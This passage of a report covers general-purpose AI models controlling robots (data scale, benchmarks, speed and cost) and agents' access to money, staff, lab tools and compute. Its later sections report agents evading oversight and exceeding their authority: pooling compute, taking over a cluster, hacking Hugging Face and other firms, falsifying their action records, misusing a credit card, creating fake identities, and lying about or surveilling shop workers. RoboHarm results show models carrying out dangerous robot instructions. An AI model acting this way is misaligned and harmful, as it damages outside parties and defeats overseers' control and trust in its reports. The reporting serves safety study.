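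The largest robot data sets are much smaller when measured in hours:

| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| π0, people controlling robots remotely | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| GR00T N1.7, video filmed from a person's viewpoint | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| GEN-1, mostly people wearing recording devices | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| Goldberg's comparison with text | about 880 million | 100,000 |

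Teleoperation can't close a gap of this size on its own. A thousand people each controlling robots for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to produce 880 million hours. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now, and letting them collect data as they work.

Human video is growing much faster. Wallstreetcn reports that Index receives about 35 minutes of new video every second, or 50,000 hours a day. At that rate it would match GEN-1's half a million hours in ten days and reach 880 million hours in about 48 years. Every 1,000 hours of the recordings include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. This variety may matter more than volume, as Kadam and Parsa report from the tests of RT-1, RT-2's predecessor.

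Several developers have found that robots can learn from video of people, even though it doesn't record motor commands or how hard a person is gripping, and a human hand is very different from a two-fingered gripper. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.5 succeeded with unfamiliar objects 15% of the time, and 55% after further training that included videos of people handling them. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes a similar finding by Physical Intelligence, whose models scored about twice as well in some situations after the company added human video to their training. The human video helped only after the models had trained on enough varied robot data.

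Simulation can produce unlimited practice, and it works especially well for walking and balance. The whole-body controller in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to a grip. Video generators can also produce training data. NVIDIA used one to create artificial robot recordings of 12 kinds of action, and GR00T N1.5 learned to perform some of those actions.

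Goldberg's comparison gives a sense of scale, but there is no reason to think that robots need exactly as many hours as language models. A ten-year-old can handle most household objects after roughly 47,000 waking hours, but that isn't a reliable target for robots either, because children's bodies and brains evolved for this. The rate at which performance improves with more data is better evidence of how much robots need. Both Figure and Generalist report steady improvement, and Generalist has not yet seen it level off. Holson gives a less encouraging estimate, that each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data.

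### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues that much of this data is the wrong kind. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* makes the following case:

1. Human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people become clumsy at delicate tasks when their fingertips are numb.
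2. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already found good ways to record them.
3. No comparable way of recording touch exists, and video leaves it out.
4. More video will therefore not produce human-level dexterity.

The Humanoid Olympics are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Holson expected tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone. A camera near the fingers can capture the rubber tips bending and the bread flattening under the knife, and the model can estimate the force from those images. Holson told Scientific American that this works far better than he had expected.

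But Brooks's argument is about human-level dexterity, and robots that take four to ten times as long and fail half the time are well short of that. Cameras are also little help when a hand is searching inside a pocket. Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, and credits the combination with new abilities such as picking out single pills. A direct test would be to train the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without touch. If the camera-only version became as fast and reliable as a person, Brooks would be wrong about how much robots need touch.

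### Memory, long jobs and wear

Most of these tests last seconds or minutes, but assembling kitchen cabinets can take a person hours. Robots often have too little memory for such jobs. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs respond only to the current moment. A robot with no memory can't tell by looking at a pot of soup whether it has already added the salt.

Simply giving the model a longer history creates other problems. Processing hours of video takes a lot of computation, and the model may learn misleading patterns from it. In demonstrations, for example, a moving arm usually keeps moving, so a model that is given its past movements may learn to continue them when it should stop.

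GEN-1.5 has a memory of 30 seconds. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a method for tasks longer than ten minutes, in which the model compresses older observations into text. Understanding AI puts the limit at 15 minutes. Some robot companies hope to leave longer planning to general-purpose models. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from carrying out the tasks, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan.

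None of these tests measures reliability over months either. A household robot that did 20 tasks a day with a 99% success rate would fail about six times a month. To show that it failed no more than once a month, testers would need about 1,800 consecutive successes. GEN-1 reached that number with blocks, but a household robot would have to match it on varied chores while its motors, cables and grippers wore down.

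According to Infobae, Helix 02, the predecessor of Helix 2.5, ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours in a setting where Figure had already collected data. Even if a single robot worked all 200 hours, five years of eight-hour days would be 73 times as long.

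## Tests of general-purpose models controlling robots directly

The robot models in the previous section learned from recordings of robots or of people at work. A general-purpose model gets no such training, so its results with a robot show how far abilities learned from text, images and computer tasks carry over to the physical world. Until late summer 2026, general-purpose models could program a robot but could rarely get it to pick up an object and put it in the right place. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, can often do this, but it is very slow and fails at most tasks that need careful turning or fitting.

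### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

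Most of the advantage for the team with Claude came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. False claims online led the other team to give up on the easiest of several ways to do this until the organisers gave it a hint. Claude Opus 4.1, the leading Claude model at the time, had got stuck at the same step when Anthropic let it try alone. The experiment had only two teams and lasted a single day, so it can't show precisely how much Claude helped.

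Ten months later, a newer model needed almost no help. In *Project Fetch*, the follow-up to the first experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

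Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program walked the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People with a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, because they could see where each nudge sent the ball and adjust the next one. The robot's own software handled the walking throughout, so the experiment mostly tested programming and tool use.

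### Four ways to connect a model to a body

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from several companies, mostly in simulation. They used four kinds of control:

- In direct control, the model chooses every force or movement itself.
- In programmatic control, it writes a Python program that reads the sensors and sends the commands.
- In policy control, it instructs a trained policy, which works out the movements.
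- In reinforcement learning, it designs a reward, trains a new policy with it and then runs that policy.

When the models controlled a robot arm directly, they succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts at 40 kitchen-style tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), has a success rate of 86% on the same benchmark.

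Legged robots were even harder to control. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command, but no model got a collapsed humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, to stand up. Several models did write programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

In another test, the models supervised MolmoAct and could change any movement they flagged as a mistake. All of them did far better than they had alone, but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview in particular overrode movements that would have worked. However, it succeeded in a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone.

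The information a model received also strongly affected its performance. One tool let the model move a cursor over the gripper camera's image and reported which object was under the cursor and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved navigation for every model, but depth maps made little difference. A low score can therefore be partly due to the harness, and a model may show more skill with a better one.

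In trials with a real four-legged robot, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. None of the models could steer the robot through a full lap of the office corridors.

### How GPT-6 Astra moves a robot arm

Robocurve, an independent tester of robot models, saw a large jump in performance when Astra came out. Understanding Robots reports that on one task, putting a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra succeeded 95% of the time.

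Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran more than 2,000 trials to find out what Astra could and couldn't do. Their harness, GPT-GEAR, contains no trained robot policy. It works like this:

1. The harness gives Astra the current camera images and the robot's position. It can also supply a demonstration of the task.
2. Astra writes a command that states how far the robot's hand should move, how it should turn and how wide the gripper should open.
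3. Ordinary control software checks that the joints can make the movement and carries it out in small steps.
4. The harness returns new images and reports how far the hand is from its target.
5. Astra corrects the movement or goes on to the next one. It can also look up earlier images.
6. When Astra judges the task complete, the harness checks whether it is. If not, Astra continues until it runs out of attempts.

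Each command gives a change from the hand's current position, so the target is

*p*_target = *p*_now + Δ*p*

with a similar rule for rotation. The software moves the hand at most 1 cm per step and by default takes up to ten steps per command. If a mug is 12 cm away and Astra asks for all 12, the hand will stop 2 cm short. The feedback shows the remaining distance, and Astra can then ask for another 2 cm.

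The sixth step makes the simulated tests easier than real work, because the simulator tracks whether a drawer is fully closed, while a robot in a kitchen usually has to determine that itself.

Astra matched or beat trained policies on four of five established benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra | A leading trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One arm, household objects, varied scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% |
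| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms working together | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Gripping and inserting with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | Precision, memory and longer tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | A humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Zhou and colleagues call this performance zero-shot because Astra was not trained on the benchmarks, but its prompts included demonstrations with images, written steps and recorded movements. Full demonstrations raised its success rate on five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks from 64% to 86%. Some of the trained policies' scores come from the policies' developers, who ran more trials.

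Even so, the change since July is large. LIBERO-Plus is built from the tasks on which no general-purpose model had exceeded 5.5% under direct control. Demonstrations and a different harness explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it, since the score without demonstrations was 64%.

### Understanding a task and carrying it out

Astra is much better at interpreting tasks than at carrying them out. Across the five benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that its success rate was 73% on tasks that depended on interpreting an instruction or a rule, but between 33% and 36% on those that required long sequences, precise placement or complicated turning. The tasks also differ in other ways, so these numbers don't isolate each ability, but the failures also suggest that execution is the weaker skill. In one trial, Astra correctly opened a drawer to put a bowl in it, but the open drawer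 then blocked the arm from reaching the bowl.

The mix of tasks can therefore decide which model comes first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that, on RoboDojo, Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, a task the best trained policies did better. Astra briefly led the ranking, but a couple more tasks requiring precision might have put another model on top.

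Other general-purpose models have the same weakness. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the RoboColiseum benchmark, using the same harness for each. The models scored 86 to 99% on following instructions but only 39 to 47% on general handling of objects, where the leading trained policies scored 63 to 66%. None of the general-purpose models could stack bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim.

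Zhou and colleagues designed another test, LIBERO-GeoMotion, which combines simple instructions with complex movements. A robot might have to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, or stand a book upright in a slot. Astra completed 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations and half of the scenes with them. On one task, placing two mugs with their handles facing particular ways, it succeeded in none of the four scenes without demonstrations and all four with them. It never put a package away in a drawer, with or without a demonstration.

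The results on a real two-armed robot follow the same pattern:

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block to a plate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

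With 25 attempts, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 61%, and a different choice of tasks could change the result further. The failures are more informative than the rate. The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the robot had to grip it across the middle, but Astra sometimes tried to grip it lengthwise. In the cup task, Astra gripped the block well but turned the wrist to its joint limit and couldn't finish. In another trial, the robot knocked the shelf over.

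Astra could use a demonstration to do something it hadn't been shown. After seeing one example of pouring, it tipped two objects into the drawer at once.

Touch sensors also helped. On five simulated tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 14% with cameras alone to 50% when the harness added the measured forces as text. Showing Astra the raw images from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%. This partly supports Brooks's argument that cameras miss something important, although Astra still failed half the time with cameras and force readings.

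### Single movements and whole jobs

NVIDIA tested Astra on RoboLab's 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, on which the trained policy π0.5 scored 28%. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It succeeded in 66.3% with a simpler method, in which it issued movements directly. The best specialised model on the benchmark's public ranking scored 51.0%, but NVIDIA did not run that model itself, so the test conditions may have differed. The better of the two specialised models NVIDIA did run, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, scored 36.8%.

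*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test in which the company Artificial Analysis gave nine models ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 robot. The models wrote programs to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes for the real attempts, which took place in rooms it hadn't seen.

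The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing a package. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. The robot had three-fingered hands, but every time it managed to put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile.

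The Robots' Last Exam benchmark sets still longer jobs, based on real occupations, in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and offices. The Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results, published on 28 November 2026. None of the nine models tested completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. When the models instead controlled free-floating grippers, with no arms to get in the way or reach their limits, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one.

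Claude Fable 5.2 did much better when the testers split the work into short tasks and prepared the scene for each, completing 46 of 80. In a café or an office, no one would be there to reset the scene after every step. These results make it unlikely that a general-purpose model could yet work there alone, even with a capable robot.

### The speed gap

Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested produced about one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times as fast to keep the robot upright.

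A simple model of falling shows why the delay matters. If a body with its weight one metre above the ground starts to lean by a small angle *θ*₀, and nothing corrects it, the angle after *t* seconds is approximately

*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t* √(*g*/*L*))

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *L* is one metre. A lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. By the time the model sends its next command, the robot is on the floor.

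Sending commands in batches, as many VLAs do, doesn't make up for slow responses. A model that answers every five seconds would have to choose 415 commands for each joint in advance and predict every slip and bump. If response speeds doubled each year, closing the speed gap would take about eight years.

The successes so far are mostly with robot arms, because an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over while it waits for the model. The waiting still makes the work very slow. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as a group of trained policies, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long. In a comparison from Understanding Robots, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to remove a piece of paper covering a bowl and put a block in the bowl, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

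### The cost of a successful task

In NVIDIA's test, Astra's more successful method cost $36.40 per completed task and used 30.9 million tokens, while the simpler method cost $1.96. Over 100 attempts, the more successful method would complete about eight or nine more tasks but cost about $2,600 more, or roughly $300 for each extra success. The simpler method took an average of 18.6 seconds per response, while the specialised policies responded in milliseconds.

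Better harnesses have cut costs quickly. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The new harness let Astra change the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for another response in between:

| | Original harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
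| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |
| AI cost per success | $328.68 | $12.72 |

The cost per success fell 26-fold with no change to the model.

A person earning $25 an hour who took ten seconds to stand up three bottles would cost about 7 cents in labour. Even at the new cost, Astra is about 180 times as expensive, not counting the robot. If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for exam questions, Astra would match the person's cost in about two years, or in about three and a half at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. Better harnesses could shorten these times. The price may not matter much for a robot that works in a dangerous place.

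*Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can complete a task faster when it starts with useful information. In all 30 trials, the simulated robot drove up to a lift and pressed the call button. This took an average of 17 minutes when the model had only basic controls. Files specifying the robot's exact shape and camera positions cut the time to about 7 minutes, and a full record of one earlier success cut it to about 5. A description of the robot in words didn't help.

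The same information worked on a real robot in a different lobby. The simulation files cut the average time by 53% and the record of a simulated success cut it by 50%, but each figure comes from only three trials per condition.

Huang and colleagues removed parts of their harness one at a time. When they removed the description of the gripper's shape, Astra's average time on ten simple tasks rose from 32.5 to 68.3 minutes, and its successes fell from nine to seven. In a separate test with four versions of a block-in-box task, removing the history of earlier actions cut successes from four to two, because Astra kept repeating a placement that had failed. The samples are too small to measure the effect on success well, but the increase in time is substantial.

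### Whether robots will still need small models

In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that the robotics researchers now work under the company's chief research officer. The applied and hardware teams joined the organisation run by its president. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), OpenAI said its researchers had expected at the start of the year that robots would need models like Sora, the company's video generator, but then found that general-purpose models such as Astra could control robots directly.

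OpenAI presents the reorganisation as a way to speed up its work on robots, and it is still developing a humanoid. But the company was also under pressure to cut costs. It had a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and had already dropped Sora. The reorganisation shows what OpenAI expects, but it is only weak evidence that one large model will be enough.

Researchers outside the company are divided on whether a single model could handle both reasoning and movement. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one might eventually be very good at both. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, arguing that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sees a place for small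 models on the robot's own computer.

Robot companies also have data that AI laboratories lack. Russ Tedrake, who teaches at MIT and runs the start-up Walden Robotics, says that their machines already work in factories and that this experience helps them adapt to each job.

For now, the tests support splitting the work between a large model and other control software. In the humanoid benchmark, separate software kept the robot balanced, and even in Zhou and colleagues' "direct" control, ordinary software moved the joints. If a small, fast controller handles the movements, as in Figure's Helix, the large model doesn't need to be 400 times as fast.

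But a large model might eventually produce the small controller itself. During the lift experiment, Astra, without being asked, wrote a short program that alternated small movements with checks for whether the button had lit up. After He and colleagues turned it into two reusable routines, the final approach took about 30% less time. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours to train policies for walking robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently produced the best ones, but none of their policies could get the humanoid up from the floor.

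If general-purpose models get better at training the small models that control robots, robots will still need those small models, but AI developers may not need specialised robot companies to build them. A good test would be to give a general-purpose model an unfamiliar robot and a week of computing time, then compare the policy it trains with the best one from a robot company.

### LeCun's objection

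LeCun has long argued that a model can't learn how the physical world works from language alone. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it, and that even a vastly larger language model would therefore never learn it.

Astra's results don't test that claim directly, because it learned from images as well as text. They count against the broader view that general-purpose models can't acquire enough physical understanding to control a robot. Astra could use ordinary camera images and information about the cameras to estimate how far away objects were, with an average error of 2 to 4 cm in three examples from Zhou and colleagues. It could also use those estimates to pick things up.

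The failures fit LeCun's view better. LeCun wants AI to predict how an action will change the world, and Astra often seems to do this badly. It knocked over a vase while moving a mango past it, and it opened a drawer that then blocked its way. A person would usually foresee both problems. Demonstrations help, but they may just supply a plan the model couldn't have worked out by itself. If a later general-purpose model did well on LIBERO-GeoMotion without demonstrations, LeCun's objection would hardly apply to moving objects with a gripper.

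### Harmful instructions

Robocurve's RoboHarm test examined whether models refuse requests to do something dangerous with a robot. People gave all the instructions, so the test measures compliance and provides no evidence about a model's own aims. The five tasks were stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in a pot of water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup (Tom's Hardware, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*).

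Each model had 20 trials per task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every trial that involved stabbing the doll but refused nothing else. GPT-6 Astra refused only twice, once with the burner and once with the power bank. Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, while Fable completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, a newer version of the VLA in Anthropic's tests, completed only 6 of 71, which reflects a lack of skill rather than caution.

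The doll task was the only one whose instruction named a violent act and the only one whose target looked human, so the test can't show which of the two led Fable to refuse.

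## What AI agents in use can already reach, and when they have overstepped

When researchers test an AI on a robot, they supply the machine, the computing power and the task. Outside such tests, some companies have begun to give agents budgets, employees and laboratory instruments, mostly as experiments. Several times in 2026, agents got into computer systems that nobody meant them to enter.

### Money

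An agent with a budget and a way to pay can spend money, but to keep running without its funder, it would also have to earn at least as much as it spent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test, run with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices.

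The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Anthropic recalled in December 2025 that employees had talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

The second phase went better. The Decoder reports that newer models and tools made the business profitable and that it expanded to New York and London, though people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Anthropic found the agents still needed substantial human support.

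Andon Labs has since tried the same thing with an ordinary shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent named Luna, which chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, Blooloop reports. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that the earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understands its finances better. Luna still bought too much stock, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

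After 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, reported growing revenue and deals with local artists but acknowledged that novelty would not pay for a three-year lease. The agent isn't a reliable source on its own performance, since it falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea.

Agents can also make deals for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings over Slack, a messaging service, and nobody approved the individual deals. Anthropic ran the market four times and carried out the exchanges from one run. The owners had agreed to this beforehand, so the agents were using authority the owners had given them.

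Getting money without permission has proved harder. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a test that had gone wrong, tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed each time. But having no money within reach is a better safeguard than a rule against spending someone else's. Anthropic found in its training records that the same model, during a simulated task, had come across a colleague's credit card and used it to buy a ticket without clear permission. The model had reasoned that the purchase was acceptable because it was in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing.

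### Accounts and identities

Mythos 5 sought the phone number to open an email account, which it needed to register with PyPI, a public repository of software for the programming language Python. The checks delayed it, but it eventually found a way to register without a phone number.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's human maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused.

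A legal identity is much harder for an agent to get. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary. An agent without a person or company behind it would face the same obstacle with any contract that needs a legally recognised signature. It could try to persuade someone to sign for it, which is a reason to consider agents' access to people as well as to accounts.

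### People who do physical work

An agent that hires people for physical work has to find them, tell them what to do and arrange payment. Luna advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent did the same for a café, and also screened CVs and made the job offers. In both businesses, a lead agent runs the business and oversees other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics.

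The results have been uneven. Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after mishandling the list of countries on a contractor platform. It also monitors employees through the shop's security cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies Luna's false statements and surveillance as direct harms, but this classification is partly AI-generated and based on news reports.

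Petersson says the businesses have no human decision-makers, but Andon Labs holds the lease and has put worker protections in place. The shops therefore show that people will take a job from an agent when a company backs it. They are weak evidence that people would work for an agent with no legal identity, no known owner and nobody to complain to. Such an agent might find it easier to get people to run one-off errands, because a courier paid in advance has less reason to ask who the customer is.

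### Laboratory machines

An agent can operate a machine only if the machine accepts commands from software and the agent knows what the commands do. Laboratories have found it difficult to control instruments through software even without AI, because each instrument tends to have its own interface. Specialists may need weeks or months to connect several of them.

In August 2026 Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard to shorten this work to hours or minutes. It is a common format for the software that connects a device to a computer. Each device accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and comes with a file that describes what it can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The file can also include facts that used to exist only in a paper manual or a technician's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm.

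The early users include companies and universities:

- At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras to measure how the effect of a substance changes with its dose. The experiments went about three times as fast as before.
- At the University of Washington, an agent watched a machine copy DNA and stopped the process at the right moment.
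- At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller for lasers that have to stay at a very precise frequency. When a laser drifts off, the controller recovers the frequency without human help 99.3% of the time.

If a laser drifted off ten times a day, QuEra's controller would need a person's help about once every two weeks. That is reliable enough to free a scientist for other work, but a laboratory with no people would eventually stop.

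At the biotechnology company Genentech, a Claude agent ran a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Some samples foamed, causing errors that Claude mistook for software bugs, and the researchers had to explain that the problem was physical. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight because the model learns about the physical world through text and images.

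These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, who had reason to choose successes, and most come without an error rate. In nearly all of them, the agent ran and adjusted a procedure for a purpose that scientists had chosen. Claude explored a little on its own when aligning a laser. It nudged the laser, checked the beam's position with a camera and tried again. Then, like Astra at the lift button, it replaced slow reasoning with a fast routine by writing a script that could do the whole job with one command.

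The standard doesn't yet work with machines that have no programming interface, but manufacturers are working with Anthropic to change that. Doosan Robotics is testing the standard with its robot arms, and Universal Robots plans to support it. Routine decisions by equipment makers are therefore extending agents' reach into the physical world, even if none of those makers intends to give an AI a body.

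### Computing power

All the other kinds of access depend on computing power, because an agent can act only while a computer is running its model. The operator normally provides and pays for the computer. To keep running after the operator stopped paying, an agent would need either both a copy of its model and processors to run it on, or an account with a company that sells the use of a model.

Running agents on a large scale is expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of AI credits in a few weeks of studying one incident. A boutique that sells candles and board games is unlikely to earn that much in the same time.

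The agents in that incident gained computing power without paying for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents working on separate tests found ways to communicate that let them pool the computing power OpenAI had given each of them. Some later gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers inside OpenAI. The company's security monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests.

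### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. The models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got past both restrictions. Between 8 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

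OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most had started with tasks that turned out to be impossible. They already had the answers they were supposed to find, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

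Much of this is an extreme case of cheating on a test, which involves only the first of the three grades of self-direction. But some agents went further: they stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. This comes close to the second grade, managing sub-goals. It is also what instrumental convergence predicts, since agents with a hard enough goal sought access that nobody had asked them to seek.

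It is not good evidence of the third grade, because the agents' projects still served the aim of passing a test that OpenAI had set, even if individual agents lost sight of their part in it. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, again to fool the grader, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified parts. Falsifying records is more worrying than ordinary cheating because people use them to find out what an agent has done.

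Some agents read the message board, decided that the attack was wrong and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI hadn't prepared its models for this kind of pressure, and now trains them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, agrees that it was a major warning and says it might be the last one people get.

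### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. The testing company Irregular had built exercises in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of information. A mistake in the set-up gave Anthropic's models access to the real internet, so they didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

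Other developers' models had the same opportunity. Griffin and Metz report Meta's case in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and Reuters covers Google's in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has published few details |
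| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company and deleted records | No, though it recognised in all four runs that the company was real |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | No, and it kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Yes, once it concluded that they were real |
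| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into an outside service | Meta's statement gave no details |
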